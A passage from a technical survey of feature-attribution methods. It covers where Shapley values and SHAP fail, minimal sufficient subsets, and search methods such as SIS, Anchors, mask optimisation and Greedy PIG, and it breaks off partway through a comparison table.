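If feature 1 is 1, the output copies feature 2, and otherwise it copies feature 3. At (1,0,1) the output is 0. Features 1 and 2 guarantee this, and no other minimal subset does, so feature 3 is irrelevant. Its Shapley value comes from four comparisons:

| Features already known | Average output | After adding feature 3 | Change | Weight |
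|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum gives feature 3 a score of 1/8. The score comes entirely from cases where feature 1 is still unknown, so the model might copy feature 3.

At (1,1,1) the same model outputs 1, and the minimal sufficient subsets are {1,2} and {2,3}, so all three features are relevant. But feature 1 has a Shapley value of zero. If only feature 2 is known, adding feature 1 raises the average output from 3/4 to 1, because the model then always copies feature 2. If only feature 3 is known, adding feature 1 lowers the average from 3/4 to 1/2, because the model then ignores feature 3. These two changes have equal weight and cancel, and adding feature 1 changes nothing when neither or both of the other features are known.

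Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that, for any number of features from three up, there are models in which an irrelevant feature has a nonzero Shapley value. Their construction works like a bank that applies a lenient rule to existing customers and a stricter rule to everyone else, where anyone who passes the strict rule would also pass the lenient one. Suppose an existing customer fails the lenient rule. Any features that guarantee refusal under the lenient rule also guarantee it under the strict one, so customer status is never needed to guarantee refusal and is therefore irrelevant. Yet being a customer raises the chance of approval when the rest of the application is random, so customer status has a positive Shapley value.

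An irrelevant feature can even have the largest score in absolute value. Another of their models outputs 1 only if feature 4 is 1 and exactly two of features 1 to 3 are 1. At (1,1,1,1) the output is 0, and the values of the first three features guarantee this whatever the value of feature 4. Feature 4 still has a score of 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others.

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) measured how common these cases are by checking every non-constant function of four yes-or-no features at every input. In 61.7 percent of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input, although this happened at only about 10 percent of all inputs. A relevant feature scored zero for at least one input in 11.9 percent of the functions, and an irrelevant feature ranked first for at least one input in 1.9 percent.

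Most of those functions don't resemble trained models, so real classifiers are better evidence. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) examined two published decision trees, one for diagnosing meningitis and one for judging whether fruit is ripe. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one at 151 of 768 inputs for the first tree and at 82 of 486 for the second. For five classifiers built from public datasets, the rate ranged from 11.5 to 33.3 percent of the inputs tested.

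All these figures are for exact Shapley values, whereas the SHAP software usually estimates them. In their *Inadequacy* paper, Huang and Marques-Silva compared the software's ranking with the exact ranking on six small datasets. The two matched completely for only 113 of 3,200 inputs. Users of the software therefore face estimation error as well as any problem with Shapley values themselves.

### Is a nonzero score for an irrelevant feature a mistake?

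Whether an irrelevant feature should score zero depends on what the score is supposed to measure. The Shapley formula gives a score of zero to a feature that never changes $v(S)$, whichever other features are known. An irrelevant feature meets a weaker condition, which is that it is never needed to guarantee this particular prediction. In the bank example, customer status improved the applicant's chances, but not by enough. A positive score for it accurately describes the model, and the applicant may well want to know it.

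One patient in the meningitis data shows the same thing. The tree makes a positive diagnosis, and the patient's age is sufficient for it when combined with either area of residence or the absence of vomiting. The absence of petechiae (small spots under the skin) is irrelevant, but its score is −0.143, about three times as large in magnitude as the score for vomiting, 0.045. For other patients, the presence of petechiae alone is enough for a positive diagnosis. The negative score therefore reflects evidence against the diagnosis that other evidence outweighed. Under the strict test, a minimal sufficient subset can't include such evidence, because removing it can't weaken the guarantee.

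Many of the counterexamples are of this kind. In Marques-Silva and Huang's count of four-feature functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one at 105,184 inputs, but it outranked one whose score had the same sign at only 11,776 of them. In the other 89 percent, the irrelevant feature either pushed the output in the opposite direction from the relevant features it outranked or outranked a relevant feature with a score of zero. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because an irrelevant feature plays no part in changing the prediction either. They are right about minimal changes, since they prove that no minimal set of changes that alters the prediction includes an irrelevant feature. But the feature may still affect the average output, which is what the score measures.

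They give a better example, in which it is hard to find any interpretation that makes sense of the scores. A model has one feature that can be 0 or 1 and two features that can be 0, 1 or 2. It assigns class 1 whenever the first feature is 1. Otherwise it assigns class 0, 2, 5 or 8, depending on the other two. Only the first feature affects whether the class is 1, but at (1,2,2), where the model assigns class 1, the Shapley values of the three features are 0, 1/6 and −1/2 respectively.

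These numbers come from averaging class labels as if they were quantities. The average label over all inputs is 4/3, and the scores account for this input's label being 1/3 lower. That difference is meaningless if the classes are categories such as apples, pears and plums. If we instead let $v(S)$ be the probability that the class remains 1, it starts at 1/2, becomes 1 once the first feature is known, and doesn't depend on the other two. The scores are then 1/2, 0 and 0, as they should be.

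### Changing the game

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) attribute the known failures to the choice of $v$, which game theorists call the characteristic function, and not to the Shapley formula itself, although two of them had written the papers against Shapley values. They propose several replacements for $v$ that fix some or all of these failures.

Setting $v(S)$ to the probability of keeping the prediction can still give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score. In the control-flow model at (1,0,1), it only changes that feature's score from 1/8 to −1/8. A stronger repair sets $v(S)$ to 1 if $S$ is sufficient under the strict test and to 0 otherwise. A feature's score is then the share of all orderings in which adding it makes the set sufficient. This is the Shapley-Shubik index, which political scientists use to measure how often a voter turns a losing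 coalition into a winning one. Irrelevant features now always score zero, and relevant ones always score above zero. For the control-flow model, the scores become 1/2, 1/2 and 0 at (1,0,1), and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 at (1,1,1).

This also answers a question that Biradar and colleagues left open. They studied ways to combine all the minimal sufficient subsets into one score per feature, and they ruled out the ordinary Shapley value because it also depends on other sets. The repaired game depends only on the minimal sufficient subsets, since a set is sufficient exactly when it contains one. *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) adopts a characteristic function of this kind and describes it as a link between explanations that select features and explanations that score them.

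The repair can make scores harder to compute. For some classes of models, fast algorithms can compute ordinary Shapley values when the filler is random, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Huang and Marques-Silva had already pointed out that computing any score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features would also reveal which features are relevant, so no fast algorithm can compute such a score for those models unless P = NP. Létoffé and colleagues also offer a simple modification of the SHAP software that removes some of the failures and adds negligible computation.

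Even the repaired scores don't show which subsets are sufficient. At (1,1,1), the scores are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 for both $f$ and $g$, yet features 1 and 2 together are sufficient in $f$ but not in $g$.

### An impossibility theorem

Jia, Saowakon and colleagues (2023), in *Sound Explanation for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, make a broader argument against scores. They consider methods that explain the difference between a model's output $F(x)$ and its output $F(x')$ at a baseline $x'$, and they define four desirable properties:

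- **Specificity:** a feature that never affects the model scores zero.
- **Additivity:** if a model is the sum of two models, its scores are the sums of their scores.
- **Completeness:** the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.
- **Baseline invariance:** two baselines with the same output give the same ranking of features.

They prove that no method has all four. The model $F(x) = x_1 - x_2$ at the input (1,0) shows why. Additivity lets us score $x_1$ and $-x_2$ as separate models. Specificity and completeness then require the whole change in $x_1$ to go to feature 1 and the whole change in $-x_2$ to go to feature 2. The scores must therefore be 2 and −1 with the baseline (−1,−1), and 0 and 1 with the baseline (1,1). The ranking of the two features reverses even though the model outputs 0 at both baselines.

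The proof is sound, but baseline invariance is a strong requirement. Feature 1 has the same value in the input as in the baseline (1,1), so it can't account for any difference between them. Its value is very different in the baseline (−1,−1). Each baseline sets up a different comparison, so it is correct for the rankings to differ.

Subsets tested with a fixed baseline also depend on that baseline. If the prediction here is positive whenever $F$ is above 0, feature 1 is the only feature that is sufficient alone with the baseline (−1,−1), but feature 2 is the only one with the baseline (1,1). The strict test avoids choosing a baseline, but it requires keeping both features if both can range from −1 to 1.

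As an alternative, Jia and colleagues propose what they call a sound explanation, a set of understandable values from which the system computes its output without using anything else. They applied it to cancer prediction from health records by selecting features for the whole dataset and retraining the model on those alone. This reduced the features from 5,427 to 83 for pancreatic cancer and from 5,610 to 86 for liver cancer. The probability that the model ranks a random patient who develops the cancer above one who doesn't fell only from 0.834 to 0.826 for pancreatic cancer and from 0.926 to 0.922 for liver cancer. Clinicians can be sure that the new models use nothing outside the list. However, they can learn little from a list of 83 features about why one patient is at high risk, and the list doesn't explain the original model.

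Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that complete and linear methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks, such as finding out whether a model relies on a spurious feature. This is a worst-case result and doesn't mean that the scores are usually uninformative. They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. Testing whether a subset is sufficient follows this advice, but it answers only that question.

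### What a subset leaves out

A subset does not show how important each of its features is. In the model $g$, the explanation {1,3} does not distinguish between its two features, although feature 2 could replace feature 1 and nothing could replace feature 3. The Shapley values of features 1 and 3, 0.083 and 0.458 respectively, show this difference.

Dropping redundant features can hide a rule that may be illegal. For example, a lender might refuse anyone who has a low income or lives in a certain district. For an applicant to whom both apply, low income is a minimal sufficient subset. An explanation that cites only income is true and sufficient, but it doesn't reveal the rule about district. Shapley values computed against an applicant to whom neither applies would give income and district half the responsibility each.

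Camburu and colleagues show that cancelling evidence disappears in the same way. One of their models adds up a beer's ratings for appearance, smell and taste. A review describes "an amazing appearance" (+1), "a good smell" (+0.6) and "a bad taste" (−0.6), so the total is 1. The minimal sufficient subset is "amazing" and "appearance", which leaves out the other two opinions. The Shapley values include them but don't show that they cancel exactly. The word "smell" gets 0.15 and "taste" gets 0.03, although the model treats the two aspects alike.

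Deleting words can also create sufficient subsets that don't reflect how the model handled the full text. Another of their models rates only taste and attaches each opinion to the nearest aspect. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing.", the second "amazing" is about smell. If we delete the first "amazing" and the word "smell", the model attaches the second "amazing" to taste, so "Tastes" plus either "amazing" is sufficient. The Shapley values are more helpful here because they give the first "amazing" 0.42 and the second only 0.08.

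Scores can have this problem too. For a model that rates only smell, the minimal sufficient subset of the review "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell." is "peculiar" and "smell", which are the words the model used. But the Shapley value of "Tastes" is 0.26, and that of "peculiar" is −0.13. Deleting "Tastes" makes "horrible" apply to the smell, so "Tastes" gets a large score for preventing a misreading that never occurs in the full review.

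### Many sufficient subsets

If several subsets are minimal and sufficient, most methods choose which one to show at random or by the order in which they examine the features. In the income and district example, that order determines whether the explanation includes the district.

One response is to return several subsets that share no features, as the SIS algorithm does. For the loan applicant at the start, this would find all three reasons for approval: the credit score, the bank balance, and age combined with purpose. But it misses some reasons when they overlap. In the beer review "Tastes good, refreshing.", "Tastes" with either "good" or "refreshing" gives the full taste rating. Camburu and colleagues note that SIS would return only one of these pairs, because both contain "Tastes".

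Listing every minimal subset gives the complete answer, but the number of minimal subsets can grow exponentially with the number of features. The majority vote over 11 features has 462, which is too many to serve as an explanation for a person, even if a computer can list them all.

Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to propose all the minimal sufficient subsets when the only feedback is whether each proposal is sufficient. They illustrate the task with a server that fails if its power supply fails, if both its disks fail, or if one disk and the processor fail. A reward for sufficiency alone is the same whether the model proposes the power supply fault by itself or with an unnecessary extra fault. Adding a penalty for size fixes this but leads the model to propose only the power supply fault, because every other minimal subset is larger.

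Their solution is to judge proposals as a group. If adding features never destroys sufficiency, each successful proposal also proves that every larger set containing it is sufficient. A proposal earns credit for the sets that no other proposal in the group proves sufficient. Take the proposals {power}, {power, disk 1} and {disk 1, disk 2}. The four components have 16 possible combinations of faults, and if these count equally, the proposals earn credit for 4, 0 and 2 of them. The second gets nothing because {power} already covers the same combinations, while the third gets credit despite its size. On logic problems with known answers, the method recovered most of the minimal subsets, while methods that scored each proposal separately recovered at most a quarter. Their other tests involved chemical reactions and the internal components of a language model, so its value for input features is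 still an extrapolation. The assumption about adding features also fails for the weaker tests of sufficiency.

A user can also state a preference for some features over others. Huang and Marques-Silva mention that researchers in logic-based abduction, the older field from which the definition of relevance comes, have studied explanations in which a user ranks or penalises the candidate features. An applicant might prefer reasons they can act on, and a doctor might prefer findings that are easy to check. But whoever sets the preference also controls what the explanation leaves out. For example, a lender could rank income above district and never have to mention the district.

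The remaining option is to count. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, describe formal feature attribution, which scores each feature by the share of minimal sufficient subsets that contain it:

$$\text{ffa}(i) = \frac{\text{number of minimal sufficient subsets that contain } i}{\text{number of minimal sufficient subsets}}$$

Irrelevant features score 0, and features that belong to every minimal subset score 1. However, the measure ignores subset size. The loan applicant has three minimal subsets, and each of the four features belongs to exactly one. All four therefore score 1/3, even though credit score was enough for approval by itself and age helped only in combination with purpose. In their *Inadequacy* paper, Huang and Marques-Silva propose giving more weight to smaller subsets. If we split each subset's 1/3 equally among its members,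 credit score and bank balance get 1/3 each, and age and purpose get 1/6 each.

If we score each feature by how many minimal sufficient subsets contain it, the top features may again not be sufficient together. The lender in the earlier example required one proof of means (salary or savings) and one proof of reliability (credit history, a guarantor or a home). An applicant with all five has six minimal sufficient subsets, each a pair. Salary and savings each appear in half of the pairs and each proof of reliability appears in a third, so the top two features are again salary and savings, which are not enough for a loan. Keeping every feature with a score above zero guarantees a sufficient set, but Izza and colleagues note that such sets are much larger than minimal ones in practice. For this lender, the set would contain all five features.

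## How is a subset found by testing a trained model?

The direct way to find a sufficient subset is to run the trained model on partly masked copies of the input and check which ones still produce the same prediction. An input with 20 features has more than a million subsets, so practical methods test only a few and need a rule for choosing which to test next.

### Removing features one at a time

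Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, introduced Sufficient Input Subsets, the SIS algorithm that returns several subsets with no features in common. It applies to any decision that the model makes when its output reaches a threshold $T$, and it works as follows:

1. Start with all the features. Try masking each one, and permanently mask the one whose loss leaves the output highest. Repeat until no features are left.
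2. Restore the features in reverse order, so that the last one masked comes back first. Stop as soon as the output reaches $T$. The restored features are a sufficient subset.
3. Mask that subset for good and repeat the first two steps on the other features. Stop when those that remain can't reach $T$ together.

Take the model $f(x) = \max(0.9\,x_1x_2,\ 0.8\,x_3)$ at the input (1,1,1), with masked features set to 0 and a threshold of 0.7. The full input gives 0.9. Masking feature 3 leaves the output at 0.9, while masking feature 1 or 2 lowers it to 0.8, so the algorithm masks feature 3 first. Masking either remaining feature now gives 0. If the algorithm breaks this tie by masking feature 1 and then feature 2, it restores them in reverse order. Feature 2 alone gives 0, but features 1 and 2 together give 0.9, which meets the threshold, so the first subset is {1,2}. With those two masked, feature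 3 alone gives 0.8, which also meets the threshold, so the second subset is {3}.

The smallest sufficient subset is {3}, but the search finds it second. Each step keeps the output as high as possible, regardless of how many features that takes, and feature 3 produces the lower of the two outputs. If the subsets overlap, the search may never return the smallest one. For $\max(0.9\,x_1x_2x_3,\ 0.8\,x_3x_4)$, it returns {1,2,3} and then stops without returning {3,4}, because feature 4 alone can't reach the threshold.

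A forward search, which adds features one at a time to an empty set, would have found {3} immediately in the first example. But it does badly when features matter only in combination. If we change 0.8 to 0.5, {3} is no longer sufficient, but forward search still adds feature 3 first because features 1 and 2 have no effect on their own. It ends up with all three features, while backward search returns {1,2}. Carter and colleagues chose backward search because it handles such interactions better.

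Removing any single feature from a returned subset provably drops the output below $T$. The rebuilding step stops as soon as the output reaches $T$, so the output was still below $T$ before the last feature was restored. The earlier removal step chose that feature because removing it from this subset left the output highest, so removing any other feature would leave the output no higher.

This is weaker than being subset-minimal because, with a fixed filler, removing one feature can change the prediction and removing another can restore it. Suppose three features together give 0.9, feature 1 alone gives 0.8, features 2 and 3 together give 0.5, and the other two pairs give 0.4. The search masks feature 1 first, so it never tests that feature alone and returns all three.

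Carter and colleagues also prove that masking all the returned subsets at once changes the decision, unless the subsets together cover the whole input. The union of the subsets is therefore contrastive. If the filler alone reaches the threshold, the algorithm returns nothing.

One backward sweep over $n$ features takes $n + (n-1) + \dots + 1 = n(n+1)/2$ runs of the model. A 200-word review takes 20,100 runs, a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels takes 307,720, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would take about 1.26 billion. The runs within a step don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can do many at once. The output can recover after it first falls below $T$, so stopping the sweep at that point saves time but can give a larger subset. For one image of a 9, stopping early would have given a much larger subset than completing the sweep did.

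The main test used a neural network that predicts how a reviewer rated a beer's aroma, with a threshold of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Carter and colleagues compared their word ranking with rankings based on attribution scores, including Integrated Gradients, which sums a feature's gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the input. They used the same rebuilding step for every ranking, so all the subsets are sufficient and only their lengths differ.

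| Ranking used | Median share of the text | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| Backward search | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| Effect of masking each word alone | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% |

Most reviews had only one or two subsets. The advantage over score rankings was usually modest, but it was very large in the worst cases, where reaching the threshold with a score ranking took most of the review.

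Carter and colleagues trained 422 networks to predict whether particular proteins bind to a DNA sequence, and compared the subsets with binding patterns that biologists already knew. The subsets found by backward search were closer to the known patterns than those found by the other methods.

The subsets can also show differences between models with similar accuracy. Two networks classified handwritten digits with 99.1 and 98.3 percent accuracy, but a subset that was sufficient for one was usually not sufficient for the other.

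### Anchors

Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018, searches forward and uses random fillers. Its explanations are rules, which can allow a range of values. For example, one rule for a loan-default model is that a credit score of 649 or less is enough to predict "bad loan". For text, a rule is a set of words that must be present. In "This movie is not bad", the words "not" and "bad" are enough for a positive prediction.

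Let $D$ be a distribution over altered versions of the input $x$, let $D(\cdot \mid A)$ be the same distribution restricted to versions that satisfy the rule $A$, and let $f$ return the predicted class. A rule has a precision and a coverage:

$$\text{prec}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid A)}[f(z) = f(x)], \qquad \text{cov}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D}[z \text{ satisfies } A]$$

Precision is the probability of keeping the prediction, as in the random-filler test of sufficiency. Coverage measures how widely the rule applies. Anchors looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those that satisfy

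$$\Pr[\text{prec}(A) \ge \tau] \ge 1 - \eta$$

The required precision $\tau$ is 0.95 in the paper. The extra probability $\eta$ allows for possible error in the precision, which the algorithm can only estimate from samples.

The search starts with an empty rule and creates one candidate for each condition it could add. Sampling every candidate equally would waste model runs on poor ones, so Ribeiro and colleagues treat choosing which candidate to sample as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate corresponds to a machine, and each play draws one altered input that satisfies that candidate's rule. The reward is 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 otherwise.

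The KL-LUCB algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. At each step, it samples two candidates: the leader, which has the highest estimate, and the rival, which has the highest upper limit among the rest. It stops when the rival's upper limit is no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$ above the leader's lower limit. The leader's true precision is then within $\epsilon$ of the best candidate's, with probability at least $1-\eta$. The search then samples the leader further to determine whether its precision reaches $\tau$, and adds another condition if it doesn't.

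A forward search that keeps only one rule can't undo a bad choice. Anchors therefore uses beam search, which keeps the 10 best rules of each length and extends all of them. It returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that reach the required precision. Adding conditions can't increase coverage, so it discards any rule with lower coverage than the best anchor found so far.

The guarantee covers only the precision of the returned rule. Another rule may have higher coverage, and the returned rule may fail on inputs that $D$ rarely produces. Logic solvers can search for such exceptions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that a rule with precision below 1 is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any size, whereas a rule with precision 1 is informative for every type of model. Intuitively, a rule that holds 95 percent of the time doesn't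 settle the prediction for any particular new input, and a large enough tree can put the exceptions anywhere.

In simulations on three tabular datasets with three types of model, Ribeiro and colleagues used explanations of some inputs to predict the model's output on others. When an anchor applied, its prediction was right 93.4 to 99.7 percent of the time. LIME's linear explanations, applied to every input, were right 65.7 to 81.0 percent of the time.

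The paper then restricts LIME to its more confident predictions, using the test data to match the precision of Anchors. For logistic regression, LIME then covered more inputs than Anchors in the income data (21.6 percent against 10.7 percent) but fewer in the loan data (12.2 percent against 28.6 percent). LIME's scores can therefore generalise as widely as Anchors' rules, but real users would not know which inputs to exclude. The paper also reports a study with human users.

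Anchors work poorly near a decision boundary, where almost any change alters the prediction. For one person in the income data, the model predicted a 0.57 probability of earning over $50,000, and the anchor listed nine of the person's twelve features. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME's scores may be more useful in such cases.

### How Anchors behaves on text

The published paper describes replacing missing words with similar ones. However, *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) found that the software by default replaces each word outside the rule with the placeholder "UNK" with probability 1/2. The software also looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the highest coverage. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) notes that these two goals are equivalent with this sampling. Each word is kept half the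 time, so a rule with $k$ words holds in $2^{-k}$ of the samples.

With the default filler, an anchor can omit a necessary word if that word is repeated often enough. Suppose a model gives a positive rating only if a review contains both "very" and "good". If "very" appears five times, the chance that the software replaces all five is 1/32, so "good" alone has a precision of about 97 percent. The anchor is then just "good", although the positive rating still requires both words. If "very" appears four times, the precision of "good" alone is 93.75 percent, which is below the required 95, so "very" stays in the anchor. Lopardo and colleagues confirmed this abrupt change by running the software. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) points out that LIME removes all occurrences of a word together, which would avoid this problem.

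Lopardo and colleagues show that, for linear models, Anchors approximately selects words in order of a score. The models they study multiply each word's count by its rarity in the dataset and by a learned coefficient. An idealised version of Anchors, which tests every subset, adds words in order of coefficient times rarity until the precision is high enough.

The actual software often departs from this order. An experiment on three datasets of reviews compared each anchor with the same number of top-ranked words. The overlap, which is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either, averaged 0.69 for restaurant reviews but only 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for IMDB. When the model was less than 75 percent confident, it rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59. A confident prediction usually has many short anchors, and the software picks one more or less at random. The pattern was similar for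 neural networks, with gradients in place of the coefficients.

The random sampling also makes Anchors slow on large models. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) measured an average of 513 seconds per explanation for Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024, on one-sentence film reviews. Explanations for tabular models took 0.2 to 8.5 seconds.

Storing unfinished rules from earlier explanations reduced the time for Llama to 59 seconds. For a new input, the method retrieves the rule from the most similar earlier input, swaps each word for the closest word in the new text, and continues the search from there. This needed 87 percent fewer samples. The rules grew from 4.3 to 5.4 words and became slightly less general, with average coverage falling from 0.10 to 0.09.

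### Optimising a mask

If the model is differentiable, gradient descent can adjust all the features at once. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) treats an explanation as a form of lossy compression. The rate is the number of features kept, and the distortion is how much the output changes when random filler replaces the rest. A mask $s$ has one entry per feature, 1 to keep it and 0 to replace it. In the version that *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) gives, the aim is to find

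$$\min_{s \in \{0,1\}^n} \ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\Bigl[d\bigl(f(x),\ f(s \odot x + (1-s) \odot z)\bigr)\Bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i s_i \le k$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $d$ measures the difference between two outputs.

This is still a search over subsets, and gradient descent can't move between 0 and 1 in small steps. The 2019 paper therefore allows every value from 0 to 1. A pixel with $s_i = 0.3$ becomes a blend of 30 percent original and 70 percent filler. The size of the subset becomes the sum of the entries, and the size limit becomes a penalty:

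$$\min_{s \in [0,1]^n} \ \text{distortion}(s) + \lambda \sum_i s_i$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser mask. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (2021) restores the fixed limit $k$ on the sum, so the user doesn't have to find a suitable $\lambda$ by trial and error.

The relaxed problem can have solutions that don't correspond to any good subset. For example, if $f(x) = \min(1,\ x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$ is explained at (1,1,1) with zeros as the filler, any one feature is enough for the full output of 1. The masks (1,0,0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) have the same sum and both give an output of 1, so the objective doesn't favour either. Rounding the second mask to the nearest whole numbers gives the empty set, which has an output of 0. Keeping every feature with a nonzero entry gives all three, though one is enough. A rounded mask therefore has to be tested for sufficiency separately.

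Gradient descent can also get stuck. If the output is $0.9\,x_1x_2$ and the mask starts at zero, raising one entry alone doesn't change the output, and the size penalty pushes the entry back down. Forward search has the same problem with features that affect the output only in combination.

*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) reduces the rounding problem by optimising the probability of keeping each feature. The distortion is then an average over masks of only zeros and ones. In the example with three interchangeable features, keeping each with probability 1/3 leaves none of them about 30 percent of the time (8/27), so that solution now has a higher distortion than always keeping feature 1. Computing gradients still requires a smooth approximation to the random choices, so intermediate values don't disappear completely. The paper also describes matching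 pursuit, which uses no relaxation and repeatedly adds the feature that lowers the distortion most. Each step tests all the remaining features, so the method is practical only for small subsets.

### Greedy selection of image regions

Dividing an image into a few dozen regions makes this kind of forward search computationally feasible. At each step, a greedy algorithm adds the region that most increases a set function $F(S)$, which measures how good an explanation the set of regions $S$ is.

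Greedy search has a guarantee if $F$ is submodular, which means that a region never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it:

$$F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S) \ \ge\ F(T \cup \{i\}) - F(T) \quad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T \text{ and } i \notin T$$

If $F$ is also 0 for the empty set and never falls as regions are added, greedy search reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the highest value possible with the same number of regions (Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher, 1978).

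Redundant evidence satisfies the condition. For example, if either of two ears is enough to recognise a cat, the second adds nothing once the first is visible. Features that are useful only in combination violate the condition. For $\max(x_1x_2,\ 0.01\,x_3)$ and a limit of two features, greedy search on the model's output picks feature 3 first. Adding either remaining feature then doesn't raise the output, so the search ends with 0.01, although {1,2} would have given 1.

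Carter and colleagues consider submodularity an inappropriate assumption for learned models. Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023) note in *Greedy PIG* that a weaker form of submodularity also guarantees some constant fraction of the best value, but they regard which assumptions are realistic as a major open problem.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, use a set function that rewards a subset both for preserving the prediction and for being missed when it is gone:

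$$F(S) = v(S) + \bigl[1 - v(\bar S)\bigr]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the model's probability for the correct class when every region outside $S$ is black, and $\bar S$ is the set of those regions. The removal term helps find features that matter in combination. In the last example, $F$ is 0.99 for feature 1 and 0.01 for feature 3, because removing feature 1 breaks the pair. Greedy search on $F$ therefore picks features 1 and 2.

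However, the 63 percent guarantee can apply to this function only in a trivial case. The definition implies that $F(S) + F(\bar S) = 2$ for every $S$. If $F$ has diminishing returns, so does $F(\bar S)$ as a function of $S$, and so $F(S) = 2 - F(\bar S)$ also has increasing returns. A function has both properties only if each region always adds the same amount, and in that case ranking the regions by their individual scores would work just as well.

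Chen and colleagues use the search during training to discourage a classifier from relying on the background. They divide each image into 50 regions and select up to 10, stopping early once the selected regions alone give a confidence above 0.8. Plain greedy search compares at most 455 candidate sets, each requiring two runs of the model. If the top region lies outside the object a person has marked, the training loss penalises its contribution. A separate penalty applies to any later region that lies outside the object and increases $F$.

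Accuracy was higher with this method than with ordinary training for all three types of model on both datasets. On Saliency-Bench, it rose from 61.6 to 65.4 percent for CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, and from 41.2 to 55.9 percent for ResNet-101, an older image classifier. But three existing methods that penalise gradient-based scores outside the object reached 55.3 to 55.7 percent for ResNet-101, so most of its gain comes from using the marked objects, whichever of these methods is used.

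Two other, simpler methods used the same markings only to alter the backgrounds of training images. The subset method did slightly better on average over the six cases, reaching 68.64 percent compared with 67.64 and 67.35 percent, but at least one of the simpler methods beat it in three of the cases.

Chen and colleagues also trained an AI agent to click the right button in screenshots from Android phones. For an agent that writes its reasoning and then an action, $F$ sums the same two terms over the words of the output. The rate of successful clicks was 84.61 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, 87.69 percent with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct clicks, and 89.23 percent with their method. They trained each version only once and call the study preliminary. The reported rates are all multiples of 1/65, so the test may have had as few as 65 tasks, in which case the gain over ordinary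 fine-tuning is three clicks.

### Recomputing scores after each choice

Greedy search can also select features by their attribution scores. Greedy PIG (path integrated gradients) computes Integrated Gradients scores, selects the features with the highest scores, and fixes them at their original values. It then recomputes the scores of the remaining features and repeats.

Axiotis and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives interchangeable features equal scores, so copies of one strong feature can fill all the top places. Greedy PIG avoids this because once it has selected one copy, the others score zero.

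The same idea works with Shapley values for the lender that requires one proof of means and one proof of reliability. Salary and savings had the two highest scores, but together they were not enough for a loan. If we select salary and recompute the scores, savings scores 0 and each proof of reliability scores 1/3, so we select a proof of reliability next, which completes a sufficient pair.

Axiotis and colleagues tested Greedy PIG on 1,466 photographs by keeping the highest-ranked features and replacing the others with grey. They plotted the model's probability for its original class against the number of features kept and measured the area under the curve, which can be at most 1. Greedy PIG scored 0.85, Integrated Gradients 0.26, and the best of the other gradient-based methods 0.44. Greedy PIG and Integrated Gradients both used 2,000 gradient steps, the former in 100 rounds of 20 and the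 latter in one round, so the gain didn't come from extra computation.

However, this measure is close to what Greedy PIG optimises, and a model may become confident for strange reasons when most of an image is grey. The researchers also arranged four photographs in a grid and checked whether most of the top features for a class fell in the correct photograph. Greedy PIG passed 83 percent of the time and Integrated Gradients 66 percent, but the test used only 25 grids.

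Greedy PIG returns both a set and a score for each selected feature. Greedy region search also produces more than a set. Chen and colleagues define its ideal output as the ordering of the regions that maximises

$$\sum_{r=1}^{n} F(\text{the first } r \text{ regions})$$

An ordering gives more information than a single subset but less than a list of scores. Cutting it off at any length gives a subset, as the SIS algorithm does with its own ordering, but the positions don't show how much each region contributes. One ordering also can't always contain the best subset of every size. In $\max(0.9\,x_1x_2,\ 0.8\,x_3)$ at (1,1,1), feature 3 gives the highest output of any single feature, but the best pair is {1,2}, so an ordering that starts with feature 3 can't have that pair as its first two features.

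### Runs, guarantees and fillers

The table compares the methods for a single explanation. A gradient step requires a forward and a backward pass through the model, so it takes more compute than an ordinary run and needs access to the model's internals.

| Method | Work needed | Guarantee | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
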